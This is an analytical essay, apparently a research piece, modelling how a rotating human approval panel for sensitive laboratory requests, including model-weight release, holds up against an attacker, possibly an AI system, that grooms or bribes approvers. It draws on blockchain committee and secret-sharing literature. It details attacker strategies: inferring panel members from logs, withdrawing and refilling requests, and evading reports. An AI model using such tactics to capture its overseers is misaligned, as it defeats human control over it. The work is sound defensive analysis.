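*Analyzing the Real-World Security of the Algorand Blockchain*, by Benhamouda, Blum and colleagues, shows that if the draw is perfectly secret, an attacker who chooses its targets as it goes along captures no more of a committee than one who chose them all beforehand. The attacker can learn that an honest person is on the committee only once that person has voted, when it is too late to corrupt them. It may also learn that someone isn't on the committee, but then it has no reason to corrupt them. Because the draw admits each participant independently, ruling one out doesn't help the attacker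 work out who else is on the committee.

With perfect secrecy, the attacker's chances are those calculated for a pool that is already partly captured, so some risk remains. Benhamouda and colleagues still assume that the attacker controls at most 20% of the participating currency, and most of Algorand's committees have between 500 and 6,000 expected members.

A human panel of five falls slightly short of this result even with perfect secrecy. Its size is fixed, so every person the attacker rules out makes the others more likely to be on it. After the attacker rules out ten people, 50 remain, and the factor drops from 12 to 10.

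Even in Algorand, corrupting members after they have voted could still help an attacker. *A Lower Bound for Byzantine Agreement and Consensus for Adaptive Adversaries* (Dryja, Liu and Narula, 2020) describes how an attacker could corrupt a whole committee after its vote and use the members' keys to sign a second, contradictory vote. To prevent this, Algorand has each member erase the key before sending the message, but Dryja and colleagues consider this hard to guarantee in practice. Benhamouda and colleagues note that the deployed software replaces keys less often than the theory requires, probably because corrupting someone in the real world takes time.

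In an office, an attacker can do this by resubmitting a refused request. If the first vote revealed the names of the five panel members and the same five hear the request again, the attacker now knows who is on the panel.

Panels that serve for a term have this problem from their first decision onwards. *Solida* (Abraham, Malkhi and colleagues, 2016) describes a blockchain whose committee approves successive batches of transactions and replaces its members one at a time. The paper acknowledges that the members are publicly known throughout their service. The same applies to a standing panel whose approvers sign their decisions. Secrecy can still protect such a panel until its first decision, and it also denies the attacker advance notice of who the members are.

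### What would give the panel away in an office?

*Blockene* (Satija, Mehra and colleagues, 2020) describes a blockchain that runs on phones and shows how easily a secret draw can leak. The system uses much the same private selection as Algorand. To save battery, a phone normally contacts the system's servers only about once every ten blocks, but it checks in again shortly before its owner serves on a committee. A dishonest server can use these extra check-ins to identify the members a few minutes early, without breaking any cryptography.

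Satija and colleagues argue that it hardly matters whether the attacker can see who was drawn. The server sees little more than a member's network address, and mobile networks make it hard to send an unexpected message to one. Members could contact the briber themselves, since they know up to ten blocks ahead that they were selected, but the researchers assume that most members are honest. The draw that decides who may propose a block, the most important role, uses fresher data, so nobody can know its result until the last minute.

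An office has few of these protections. An attacker inside the company that knows an approver's name usually has their email address and desk location too. It is also easier to notice a panel preparing, for example when five people with no project in common have the same meeting in their calendars, or five accounts open the same restricted request on the same afternoon.

Even a partial leak helps the attacker. Suppose the access logs show that 30 of the 60 people couldn't have seen the request, so the attacker can rule them out. An attacker who approaches 20 of the remaining 30 succeeds 5.6% of the time, compared with 0.78% for one who knows nothing about who was drawn.

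The person who runs the lottery is an even better target. Suppose an administrator outside the pool keeps the list, and is as easy to win over as anyone else. An attacker with six approaches can use the first on the administrator and, if that works, the other five on the panel. The chance of success is $0.3 \times 16.3\%$, or 4.9%. Six blind approaches would give 0.015%, so the list makes the attack more than 300 times as likely to succeed. Algorand's method has no administrator who keeps such a list.

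The approvers themselves can also reveal who was drawn. If they meet to discuss the request, each knows the other four, so an attacker who captures one can ask for the rest of the names. Suppose the attacker works through the pool at random until it captures a panel member, then approaches the other four. With twenty approaches in total, its chance of success rises from 0.78% to 10.8%, about two thirds of what it would get from a published list. If each approver knew only about their own selection, a captured one could confirm being on the panel, but that wouldn't help the attacker choose whom to approach next.

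A corrupt approver may also approach the attacker. Name-Correa and Yildirim remark that if experts could ask for bribes, everyone in the pool would ask, whether or not they were on the panel. That protects a secret panel as long as members can't prove they are on it. An email notifying members of their selection removes this protection, and so does Algorand's proof of selection, which a member can show to a briber as easily as to the network.

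A laboratory can block some of these leaks by making everyone in the pool behave alike. If all 60 people have the same calendar entry and open the same request, the attacker can't use the calendar or the access log to tell who was drawn. This takes up 60 people's time for every decision and shows the request to 55 people who don't need to see it. Blockene's designers faced a similar choice and chose to save battery power.

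Stopping approvers from identifying one another is harder, because it means they can't meet. They would have to read the request and vote alone, and an approver who noticed something suspicious couldn't warn the others before they voted. Approvers also couldn't question the requester directly without revealing themselves to someone who may be the attacker. An intermediary could pass on their questions without names, but would then know who was on the panel and be as tempting a target as the administrator with the list.

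## How does the length of a term compare with the time needed to win someone over?

Once an attacker knows who is on the panel, the panel's main protection is that winning someone over takes weeks or months, and an approver who has stepped down by then can't approve anything.

Suppose for now that everyone takes the same time, $G$. The attacker starts when it learns an approver's name, possibly before the term begins, and has to finish before the term ends. It never controls a sitting approver if

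$$G > R + \text{notice period}.$$

In the earlier example, with four months of grooming and three-month terms, the attacker therefore needs more than one month's notice.

Cutting the notice period by a month takes away as much of the attacker's time as cutting the term by a month, and it is usually easier to arrange. Shorter terms mean more handovers and less experienced approvers. A laboratory can cut the notice period by training all 60 people in advance and announcing the panel on the day it starts work.

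Publishing the rota for the whole year weakens the protection that short terms give. Suppose winning someone over takes six months and terms last only three, but the laboratory announces all four of the year's panels on 1 January. An attacker who starts grooming all the members that day has won over the third and fourth panels by the end of June, and controls both from their first day. The short terms protect only the first two panels, which have finished serving by then.

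The same condition applies to blockchain committees. In many of the systems that Liu and colleagues survey, computers earn committee seats by solving a puzzle in one epoch and serve in the next. Solving the puzzle exposes their identities, so an attacker may have almost two epochs to try to corrupt a member. Liu and colleagues therefore require a corruption time $\tau$ of more than two epochs. This corresponds to a human panel whose notice period is as long as its term, for which the condition becomes $G > 2R$. A laboratory that gave that much notice but compared the grooming time only with the term would allow terms twice as long as it should.

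Abraham and colleagues' design gives attackers less advance notice of who will join the committee. In an earlier system, a newly elected member had to wait for more blocks to be added after the one recording its election, and attackers could read that record in the meantime. In the new design, the sitting committee confirms the member by vote, and the member starts work immediately.

How long corruption takes is much less clear. In 2021, Liu and colleagues found no discussion of it in existing designs and left it for future research. Abraham and colleagues assume that a member will have left the committee before an attacker can corrupt it, even if the attacker starts as soon as the member wins its seat. They add that whether this holds in practice "remains to be examined".

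A later design, described in *Dynamic Probabilistic Reliable Broadcast* (Anikina, Bezerra and colleagues, 2023), does give a figure. Small groups of computers, called witnesses, check each message, and the choice of witnesses depends on a stream of random numbers. In a network of 1,024 computers that handles 1,000 messages a second, the choice takes about 10 hours to become unpredictable again. The witnesses have a second job to do one such period later, so the design is meant for attackers who need at least two periods, or about 20 hours, to corrupt a computer. With this figure, an operator can at least ask whether a real attacker would be that slow.

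### When some people give in quickly

A single grooming time is convenient but unrealistic, because some people give in after a week and others hold out for years. The simplest way to include this is an exponential distribution with mean $g$. It describes someone who is as likely to give in during the next week as during any later week, however long the attacker has already been trying. The chance that such a person has given in by time $t$ is

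$$1 - e^{-t/g}.$$

Suppose the attacker has no advance notice and works on all five approvers from the first day of the term. If the term is as long as the average grooming time, each approver has a 63% chance of giving in before it ends. The binomial formula gives a 74% chance that at least three give in by then.

Grooming may also happen in stages. A scammer has to make contact and build trust before asking for anything, and skipping a step would probably ruin the attempt. Suppose there are four stages, each exponential with mean $g/4$. The total still averages $g$, but it now follows an Erlang distribution with shape 4, and the chance that the attacker has finished by time $t$ is

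$$1 - e^{-4t/g}\left(1 + \frac{4t}{g} + \frac{(4t/g)^2}{2} + \frac{(4t/g)^3}{6}\right).$$

The table compares the two cases at the end of the term:

| Length of term | One stage: each approver | One stage: panel | Four stages: each approver | Four stages: panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2g$ | 86% | 98% | 96% | 99.9% |
| $g$ | 63% | 74% | 57% | 62% |
| $g/2$ | 39% | 31% | 14% | 2.3% |
| $g/4$ | 22% | 7.5% | 1.9% | 0.007% |

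The two distributions have the same average and give similar results for long terms, but for a term of $g/4$, the risks differ by a factor of more than 1,000. In the four-stage case, the attacker has to get through all four stages in the time it usually takes to finish one, and has to do this with three different people.

The safety of a short term therefore depends on how many people give in unusually fast, which a laboratory cannot learn from the average grooming time alone. Take two pools with three-month terms, no notice and an average grooming time of eight months. In the first, everyone takes exactly eight months, so the attacker never captures a panel. In the second, a fifth of the people give in after one month and the rest after nine and three quarter months. Each approver then has about a 20% chance of giving in before the term ends, and the attacker captures 5.8% of panels.

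The same uncertainty affects the choice of term length. Suppose the average grooming time is nine months and the laboratory wants the risk at the end of a term to stay below 1%. Terms can last about four months in the four-stage case, but only about one month in the one-stage case. If the laboratory doesn't know how grooming times vary, it should plan for the one-stage case or something worse, since the second pool above has an even larger share of quick successes than the one-stage distribution gives.

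Advance notice raises the risk by a larger factor when grooming takes several stages. Suppose the term is $g/4$ and the attacker also gets $g/4$ of notice, as in the blockchains where identities become visible an epoch early. The attacker then has $g/2$ in total, so the table's third row applies instead of its fourth. The risk rises about fourfold with one stage, from 7.5% to 31%, and about 350-fold with four stages, from 0.007% to 2.3%.

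All these figures assume that the attacker can wait until the last day of the term to make its request. In the one-stage case, a request made at a random moment would reduce the risk from 74% to 32% for a term of $g$, and from 7.5% to 2.2% for a term of $g/4$. Attackers usually choose when to ask, but a laboratory can limit that choice by hearing its most dangerous requests only at the start of a term. If a panel serves for $g$ but may release model weights only during the first quarter of its term, the risk for those requests is 7.5%. Urgent requests that arrive after the first quarter would have to wait for the next panel.

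### Replacing approvers one at a time

A laboratory may not want to replace all five approvers on the same day, because nobody left would remember the last decision. *Solida*, the blockchain that Abraham and colleagues designed, replaces its longest-serving member each time a new one joins. *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* also limits how many computers move at once, because a committee can't decide anything if too many members are still loading the records they need. On a 3-of-5 panel, the equivalent limit is two replacements at a time, since the three trained approvers who remain can still pass a request.

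Staggered terms also protect against capture. Suppose terms last five months and grooming always takes four. If the whole panel changes at once, the attacker can control all five members during the last month. If one member changes each month, then just before each change the members have served for five, four, three, two and one months. The attacker has had enough time to win over only two of the three members it needs.

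Staggering still reduces the peak risk when grooming times vary, but by less. In the one-stage case with a term of $g$, the risk just before a replacement is 36%, compared with 74% at the end of a term when everyone changes together. With a term of $g/4$, it is 1.8% instead of 7.5%. But a staggered panel reaches its peak risk five times per term, before each replacement, instead of once.

Always replacing the longest-serving member lets an attacker predict who will stay longest. Liu and colleagues point out that the attacker can concentrate on the newest members, who have nearly a full term ahead of them. Choosing who leaves at random would make this harder to predict. But if the laboratory removed one of the five members at random each month, about 11% of members would still be there after ten months, which is twice the average stay. Random departures therefore also need a maximum term.

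### How computers recover from a break-in

Replacing or restarting computers can give much stronger protection. Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, introduced the mobile adversary, an attacker that moves through a network as a virus does. In their model, the attacker has a fixed number of pebbles, which it places on computers at the start of each round, and it controls any computer with a pebble on it. Because it can move the pebbles between rounds, it may control every computer at some time, but never more than a set fraction at once.

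When a pebble leaves a computer, the computer restarts. It loses its working memory, loads a clean copy of its software from a chip the attacker can't overwrite, and gets new random numbers. From then on it is as trustworthy as a computer the attacker has never touched.

Restarting servers doesn't by itself protect a secret, because the attacker remembers what it stole. Suppose the secret is 20, and three servers hold shares of 5, 12 and 3 that add up to it. An attacker who breaks into a different server each month will have all three shares after three months, even if each server restarts immediately after the break-in.

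Proactive secret sharing solves this by changing the shares while keeping the secret the same. In each period the servers jointly pick random numbers that sum to zero, such as −4, +1 and +3, and add them to their shares. The new shares are 1, 13 and 6, which still add up to 20. The servers then delete the old ones. An attacker who stole the 5 and the 12 before the change and the 6 after it has 23, which is useless. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime, so that a single share reveals nothing, and many let a subset of the servers recover the secret.)

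The attacker must now steal enough shares within one period. *Efficient Dynamic-Resharing "Verifiable Secret Sharing" Against Mobile Adversary* (Alon, Galil and Yung, 1995) notes that this is harder than stealing them over the secret's whole life. For example, suppose five servers hold a secret that any three can recover, and the attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into each server in any month. Without renewal, the attacker has an 86% chance of collecting three shares within a year. With monthly renewal, it must break into three servers in the same month, and its chance of doing so within a year is 9.8%.

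More frequent renewal helps further if the attacker needs time for each break-in. In *Proactive Secret Sharing with Constant Communication*, Falk, Noble and Rabin found a way to renew shares in which each server exchanges messages with only a few others instead of all of them. They suggest that this saving would allow shorter periods, so an attacker could reach fewer servers in each one. The same argument supports shorter terms on a human panel.

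### Why rotation does less for people

Falk and colleagues say that proactive secret sharing requires servers that can be rebooted into a clean state and can permanently delete data. Ostrovsky and Yung also limit their results to computers that can erase part of their memory, and say that protection against a mobile adversary would otherwise be impossible.

A captured approver who is replaced can return on a later panel, still captured. If five approvers are drawn at random from 60 people each term, each person has a 1-in-12 chance of serving in any given term. With three-month terms, someone who stays captured for two years after stepping down has a 50% chance of serving again within those two years. With monthly terms the chance is 88%, because there are three times as many draws.

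The handover between terms can also help an attacker. *Proactive RSA*, by Frankel, Gemmell and colleagues, splits a signing key among several servers and renews the shares at regular intervals. It counts a server broken into during a renewal as corrupted in both the period before and the period after. Similarly, an approver who has been won over can pass on the attacker's arguments when briefing a successor.

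Rotation still makes the attacker's job harder, because choosing whom to corrupt no longer determines which seats the attacker controls. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for a blockchain that reshuffles its committees every round. In their model, the attacker chooses its targets before it knows the next round's committees, and corruption takes at least one round to work. By the time a computer is corrupted, the shuffle has reassigned it in a way the attacker couldn't predict, so even if the attacker aimed at one committee, the corrupted computers are spread at random across all of them.

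An attacker who grooms sitting approvers too slowly wins them over only after they have left the panel, and then depends on a later lottery to seat at least three of them together.

This protection depends on drawing approvers at random. *SoK* describes how, if a blockchain never reshuffles its committees, an attacker's computers can leave and rejoin the network until they land on the committee they want, and gradually build up enough members to control it. A laboratory that lets approvers swap dates or volunteer for vacant seats gives an attacker a similar way to choose a panel. If the attacker has captured six people, a random draw gives it a 0.54% chance of capturing a panel, but if three of the six can swap onto the same panel, the attacker controls that panel.

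### How many captured people build up?

The captured stock depends on how fast people enter it and how fast they leave. Suppose the attacker captures $r$ people a month, and each stays captured for an average of $L$ months. With $c$ people captured, about $c/L$ of them leave the stock each month, so the stock changes at the rate

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = r - \frac{c}{L}.$$

It stops growing when $r = c/L$, which gives

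$$c = rL.$$

An attacker who captures one person a month and keeps each for six months eventually holds six people at a time. In a pool of 60, that produces the 0.54% risk per panel given earlier. The risk rises to 5.0% if each capture lasts 12 months, because the attacker then holds 12 people, and to 31% if it lasts 24 months and the attacker holds 24.

The term length $R$ does not appear in this equation because moving people between the pool and the panel doesn't change how many of them are captured. A laboratory with monthly terms therefore has as many captured people as one with yearly terms, provided the attacker captures people at the same rate in both.

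Shorter terms could lower that rate if the attacker gives up on people when they leave office, because it would have less time to win each one over. But an attacker has little reason to give up on someone it has almost won over, since that person may serve again. It could keep working on people after they leave office, or work on the whole pool from the start. In either case, $r$ depends on the attacker's resources and on how easily people give in.

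As a rough guide, then, a term should be short enough that the attacker can't win over three sitting approvers before they leave. Against a permanent panel whose members are known, an attacker who captures one person a month needs only three months. Against a pool of 60 that rotates fast enough, the same attacker holds six people at a time if each capture lasts six months, and controls about one panel in 186. Shortening terms further doesn't reduce the number captured, and it adds draws each year, any of which might seat three of them.

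The stock of captured people takes time to build up. If capture lasts 24 months on average and wears off at a steady rate, an attacker who starts from nothing has about nine captured people after one year, which gives a risk of 2.1% per panel. After two years the stock is about 15 and the risk is 9.4%. They approach 24 people and 31% only after several more years. A laboratory could therefore run the system for a year without trouble and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

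The equation also gives only the average number of captured approvers. If captures happen at random times, the actual number varies around that average of six, which raises the average risk from 0.54% to 0.89%.

Assuming that the attacker never runs short of targets causes an error in the other direction. Once 24 of 60 people are captured, only 36 are left to approach. Suppose the attacker's capture rate is proportional to the number of people not yet captured, starting at one a month when nobody has been captured. If capture lasts 24 months, the number captured then settles at about 17 instead of 24, and the risk is 13% instead of 31%. If capture lasts six months, the correction is small.

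Captured people might also help to capture others. Suppose the attacker captures one person a month, capture lasts six months, and each captured person wins over colleagues at a rate of one a year. The number of captured people then settles at 12 instead of six, and the risk rises from 0.54% to 5.0%. If each captured person won over colleagues at a rate of one every six months, new captures would always outnumber recoveries, and the number would grow until the attacker ran short of people to capture.

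Ostrovsky and Yung face the same limit with viruses. They assume that infection spreads no faster than computers recover, because otherwise the whole network ends up infected, which they call a hopeless case. They defend the assumption by saying that network viruses are usually noticeable once active for long enough, and by citing a study in which infections grew exponentially at first and then levelled off at some fraction of the network. The assumption is harder to defend for people, because a virus scanner can check every computer each night, but a captured approver may look just like a colleague who honestly thinks the request is good.

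### Fresh recruits and gaps between terms

Since the term drops out of the equation, a laboratory has to reduce either the rate of capture or its duration. Bringing in new people reduces the duration, because captured people leave the pool along with everyone else. If capture would otherwise last 24 months, and people stay in the pool for an average of $S$ months, the two rates of leaving add up:

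$$\frac{1}{L} = \frac{1}{24} + \frac{1}{S}.$$

The next table uses a pool of 60, an attacker who captures one person a month, and recruits who arrive uncaptured:

| Average stay in the pool | Recruits needed a year | Captured stock | Risk per panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No turnover | 0 | 24 | 31% |
| 4 years | 15 | 16 | 11% |
| 2 years | 30 | 12 | 5.0% |
| 1 year | 60 | 8 | 1.4% |

Replacing just a quarter of the pool each year cuts the risk by almost two thirds. Reducing it to 1.4%, however, requires finding 60 new people a year who have clearance and can judge the requests, and few laboratories could do that.

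These figures also depend on who leaves. If approvers leave only when they choose to, the attacker can pay or persuade the ones it has captured to stay, and turnover then removes mostly honest people. Fixed limits on time in the pool prevent this. Newcomers might also be easier to win over than experienced staff. If replacing 60 people a year let the attacker capture two people a month instead of one, it would hold 16 captured approvers instead of eight. That is no better than replacing 15 people a year with recruits who are as hard to win over as the staff they replace.

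A laboratory that can't recruit many people can instead make former approvers wait before they serve again. If capture wears off at a steady rate and lasts six months on average, 14% of the approvers captured by the end of a term are still captured after a 12-month gap. If the average is 24 months, 61% are still captured. The gap therefore has to be much longer than the average duration of capture, and it fails if the attacker keeps in touch with former approvers.

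Gaps also reduce the number of people eligible for each draw. With three-month terms and a 12-month gap, members of the last four panels must sit out, leaving 40 people eligible. An attacker who knows the rule will concentrate on those 40. If it has won over six of them, its chance of controlling the next panel is 1.8%, more than three times the 0.54% it would have with all 60 in the draw. So although a gap helps against an attacker who targets sitting approvers, it makes control easier for one who is already winning over people in the pool.

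The strictest version lets each person serve only once, so nobody won over while in office could return. But each panel uses up five people, so a pool of 60 lasts for 12 panels, or three years of three-month terms. Without recruits, each draw is also easier to predict than the last. Once the eleventh panel is drawn, only five people are left, and anyone who has kept count knows three months in advance who will be on the twelfth. To keep the pool at 60, the laboratory would need 20 recruits a year.

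## How many attempts can the attacker make before one succeeds or someone reports it?

Every new panel gives the attacker another chance that the lottery will seat three of its people together. If that chance is $P$ for each panel and the lottery always draws from the whole pool, the attacker's chance of controlling at least one of $M$ panels is

$$1 - (1-P)^M.$$

With six captured people in a pool of 60, $P$ is 0.54%. The chance of seating at least one captured panel in a year is 6.3% with twelve monthly panels, 24.5% with 52 weekly panels, and 99.6% if the laboratory draws a new panel for each of 1,040 requests (20 a week). If the pool doubles to 120 and the attacker still holds six people, the chance falls to 3.5% with weekly panels and 51% with a new panel for each request.

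*Dynamically Sharded Ledgers on a Distributed Hash Table* (2024) applies this formula to groups of computers and compares it with 500,000 simulated runs. Those groups can overlap, just as one person can serve on several human panels. Overlap matters little in the base case. The attacker's chance of controlling one of twelve panels is 6.3% if people can serve more than once and 6.5% if each person may serve only once, so that the twelve panels use up the whole pool.

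The risk builds up faster in a blockchain that draws many committees at once. Kokoris-Kogias, Jovanovic and colleagues, in *OmniLedger*, criticise an earlier design whose committees of 100 each had a 2.76% chance of failure when a quarter of all computers were hostile. They put the chance of at least one failure at 97% with 16 committees over only six rounds of draws. (The formula gives 93% for those 96 draws, which is hardly more reassuring.)

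A long average time to failure can also make a system seem safer than it is. *An n/2 Byzantine node tolerate Blockchain Sharding approach* (2020) converts a one-in-a-million risk of failure every 30 minutes into more than 57 years before a failure. That is an average, and the chance of a failure within the first ten years is 16%.

The formula assumes that the laboratory knows $P$. If the attacker is instead equally likely to hold four people or eight, the risk over 52 panels is 29%. Applying the formula to the average risk per panel, 0.77%, would give 33%. That is too high because the draws aren't independent, since the laboratory faces the same attacker, weaker or stronger, all year.

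### Shorter terms, more draws

Short terms leave the attacker less time to win over a sitting panel, but they also mean more draws. Two example attackers show the two effects. The first starts grooming all five approvers on the first day of each term and gives up on them when they step down. Grooming takes 12 months on average, in the four equal stages described earlier. The second has already won over six of the 60 people in the pool and waits until three of them are drawn for the same panel. The table shows each attacker's chance of controlling a panel at some point in the year.

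| Term | Panels a year | Grooms the sitting panel | Holds six people in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 62% | 0.5% |
| 6 months | 2 | 4.6% | 1.1% |
| 4 months | 3 | 0.28% | 1.6% |
| 3 months | 4 | 0.03% | 2.1% |
| 1 month | 12 | almost 0 | 6.3% |
| 1 week | 52 | almost 0 | 24.5% |

If the laboratory doesn't know which attacker it faces, it should choose a term of about five months, where both risks are between 1% and 1.5%. The best term depends heavily on how grooming times vary. If grooming takes a single stage with the same average time, many more people give in early. The two risks then balance at a term of about one month, where each is 5% to 6% a year, and weekly panels still look bad.

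### Waiting for a favourable panel

When panels serve for a term, the attacker can hold its request back until three of its people are in office, so every draw gives it a chance to succeed. When the laboratory draws a new panel for each request, the attacker can succeed only on requests it files or tampers with, so the 99.6% figure applies only if it can do this for all 1,040 requests. An attacker who can file only one request, and cannot withdraw it, has a 0.54% chance.

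The attacker can make many more attempts if it can withdraw requests before the vote. It files a request, and its six people tell it whether the lottery picked them. If fewer than three are on the panel, it withdraws the request, blames a missing attachment, and files again the next day. Keeping the panel's names secret doesn't prevent this, because each of the six only has to know whether they were picked. After 129 filings, the attacker has a better than even chance of having drawn a panel it controls.

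Distributed systems have the same weakness. Dryja and colleagues describe fast-forwarding, in which an attacker who can block network messages makes one committee after another fail, and the system keeps electing new ones until a run of them favours the attacker. They also describe vote grinding, which works against systems where the content of a proposal influences who votes on it. The attacker writes many versions of a transaction, such as payments to itself, and submits the one that selects a friendly committee. An office would be open to vote grinding if its lottery used the text of the request as a seed, since changing a comma could then change the panel.

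The proposed remedies are to limit how long the network disruption can last, to choose committees without regard to the proposal's content, and to make each vote require a calculation that takes a fixed time however many computers work on it. *OmniLedger* penalises a computer that is chosen to run the lottery but fails to start it. The other computers ignore it for the rest of the period, even if it comes back. The office equivalent would be to bar anyone who withdraws a request after the draw from filing again that term.

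Repeated attempts are easier to detect in an office than on a network, where sabotage often looks the same as a slow connection. A clerk can notice that the same person has withdrawn the same request nine times and ask why.

The most obvious fix is to send a resubmitted request back to the same panel. The attacker then gets only one draw, but it may learn all five names and have time to try to win them over. If it approaches every panel member it hasn't already captured, and each gives in with probability 0.3, its chance of controlling that panel rises to 27%. With fresh panels, it would need about 57 resubmissions to reach the same chance. Keeping the same panel is therefore a good rule if the second hearing follows within days, but not if it follows months later.

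Limiting resubmissions works better in theory. Three hearings, each before a fresh panel, give the attacker a 1.6% chance of approval. But if each of its six captured people can file the request three times under a slightly different title, the attacker gets 18 draws and a 9.3% chance. The limit therefore has to apply to the requested action, regardless of who requests it or how they word it.

Counting refusals is probably the best remedy, provided a withdrawal after the draw counts as a refusal. The laboratory could ban a request after one refusal, but honest panels sometimes refuse sound requests by mistake. A milder rule would require three approvals at the first hearing, four at the second and five at the third. The attacker's total chance over all three hearings is then 0.55%, barely more than for one hearing. The second hearing would still rarely block a sound request. If each approver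 accepts such a request 95% of the time, at least four of the five accept it 97.7% of the time.

### Every approach is a chance to get caught

So far we have assumed that the attacker can keep trying without being reported. Now suppose that each approach wins over its target with probability $p$, prompts the target to report it with probability $d$, and otherwise fails without being reported. Suppose also that the first report ends the campaign.

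Silent failures only cost time, so set them aside. Of the approaches that end in either capture or a report, a share $p/(p+d)$ end in capture. The chance of making $c$ captures before the first report is therefore

$$\left(\frac{p}{p+d}\right)^c.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $d = 0.1$, the fraction is three quarters. The attacker has a 42% chance of capturing three people before anyone reports it, an 18% chance of capturing six, and a 3.2% chance of capturing twelve.

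Only the ratio of $p$ to $d$ matters, so either halving the persuasion rate $p$ or doubling the report probability $d$ cuts the chance of six captures from 18% to 4.7%. It may be much easier to set up a reporting line that approvers trust than to make approvers twice as hard to persuade.

Reporting may limit an AI attacker more than conversation time does. Going from six captures to twelve takes about 20 more conversations, which would take an AI system little time but would occupy a human for months. But each conversation adds a person who might report the attacker. If the attacker approaches all 60 people, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.18%.

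The attacker also has to decide when to stop recruiting people. Capturing more of them improves its odds in the panel lottery, but also makes it more likely that someone reports it before the lottery takes place. For a pool of 60, the next table multiplies the chance of reaching the lottery unreported by the chance of then winning it.

| Captures before stopping | Chance of no report by then | Risk per panel | Overall success, one draw | Overall success, 52 draws |
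|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 18% | 0.54% | 0.10% | 4.4% |
| 8 | 10% | 1.4% | 0.14% | 5.3% |
| 11 | 4.2% | 3.9% | 0.16% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 20% | 0.06% | 0.3% |

If the panel is drawn only once, the attacker's best strategy is to stop after capturing eleven approvers, which gives it about a 1 in 600 chance of success. If a new panel is drawn every week, the attacker can stop at eight and wait for a favorable draw, which raises its chance to 5.3%.

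Reporting also makes a larger pool useful again. The attacker captures an average of $p/d$ people before the first report, or three in this example, whatever the pool's size. Without reporting, an attacker who could approach everyone would control the same share of panels in a pool of any size. Doubling the pool to 120 cuts the attacker's best chance with one draw from 0.16% to 0.022%, a factor of about seven. With weekly panels, that chance falls from 5.3% to 1.0%.

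*Blockchain Scalability and Security*, by Mariani, Mariani and colleagues, relies on a similar limit, assuming that the number of false participants an attacker can run doesn't grow with the network because each one costs money. In a pool of human approvers, the risk of being reported can limit the attacker in the same way.

Reporting makes secrecy more effective in the same way. If the attacker knows the five names, it needs to capture only three of them, and reporting lowers its chance of success only from 16.3% to 13.4%. If the names are secret, its chance is at most the 0.16% in the table, even if it has time to approach all 60 people.

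But a careful attacker can lower $d$. Before asking for anything, it can spend weeks on harmless conversation, watch for signs of suspicion, and drop anyone who seems likely to report it. Suppose this lowers the report probability from 0.1 to 0.02, but also lowers the persuasion rate from 0.3 to 0.2 because the attacker drops some people who would have given in. Its chance of six captures before a report then rises from 18% to 56%. It needs about 30 approaches instead of 20, which an AI system can easily make.

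### Do captured people give the attacker away?

The formula counts reports only from people who turn the attacker down, but people the attacker has already won over could also talk. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimates how quickly people who share a secret expose it, mainly to argue that hoaxes involving hundreds of thousands of scientists could not last.

In Grimes's model, each of $N$ conspirators has a small probability $\ell$ of exposing the secret in a year, on purpose or by accident, and one leak is enough. The chance of exposure within $t$ years is

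$$1 - e^{-t\left(1-(1-\ell)^N\right)}.$$

He estimated $\ell$ from three scandals, assuming each had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was. The secrets were the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme (kept by up to 30,000 people for six years), the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated (kept by 6,700 people for 25 years), and faulty forensic work at the FBI (kept by 500 people for six years). The leak rates are about 4 in a million per person per year for the first two and 245 in a million for the third.

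Even at the highest rate, six captured approvers have only a 0.15% chance of exposing the attacker in a year. By Grimes's figures, a group of 125 could keep a secret for a century with a 5% risk of exposure at his lowest rate. He concludes that lasting conspiracies probably owe more to small numbers than to unusually discreet members. In his model, an attacker who needs three to twelve people faces so little risk of exposure that a defender can hardly rely on leaks.

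These leak rates are weak evidence. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) objects that the figure for PRISM treats everyone at the agency as a conspirator. Grimes deliberately chose large numbers of people to make his leak rates as low as possible. That is cautious for showing that huge conspiracies fail, but it could badly underestimate leaks from a small group. He mentions that 28 FBI agents were directly involved in the faulty hair analysis. Using 28 people instead of 500 raises the leak rate to 0.44% a year, and six approvers would then have a 2.6% chance of exposing the attacker each year.

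Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points to a bias in the other direction, since all three secrets came out and nobody can count the ones that didn't. Hagen also dates the Tuskegee deception from 1932, when the study began, instead of 1947, when Grimes considers it to have become unethical. That makes it a 40-year secret and lowers its leak rate by more than a third. He also reports the philosopher Dentith's objection that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. The FBI's Frederic Whitehurst, for instance, exposed fraud in which he had taken no part. If so, the rates describe the risk that colleagues find out and expose the secret, not the risk that captured people confess.

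The original paper also contained a mathematical error. When the number of conspirators changed over time, Grimes calculated the risk as if the current number had been involved from the start. As conspirators died, his curves for the total chance of exposure therefore went down, and Robbins pointed out that nobody can make an exposed conspiracy secret again. One of the comments in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) adds that statisticians had published methods for changing risks in 1972. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the risk over time instead:

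$$1 - e^{-\int_0^t \left(1-(1-\ell)^{N(s)}\right)ds}.$$

His main conclusions still hold because they assume a constant number of conspirators. The correction matters for captured approvers because their number grows. If the attacker wins over one approver a month for a year, the original formula counts all twelve as knowing the secret from January, which roughly doubles the estimated risk.

The corrected model's answer also depends on whether its unit of time is a year or a week, because $1-(1-\ell)^N$ can never exceed 1, which limits the model to at most one expected leak per unit. With yearly steps, Grimes found a 95% chance that a secret shared by 714,000 drug company employees would come out within 3.17 years. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses weekly steps and a leak rate scaled to match. With those, the same secret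 would reach a 95% chance of coming out in about 56 weeks. For six approvers, the choice of unit makes no practical difference.

A laboratory should expect most warnings to come from people who refused, because approvers who took a bribe have something to hide. An approver who was sincerely convinced might also reveal the attempt, since they may see no reason not to repeat the attacker's argument to a colleague.

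### When one report doesn't end the campaign

Both models assume that the first person to speak up stops the attacker. Hagen calls Grimes's assumption dubious and apparently false, and the three scandals support his objection. Whitehurst's superiors did nothing when he first complained. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. Several insiders had described the National Security Agency's surveillance before Edward Snowden, who, unlike them, brought documents.

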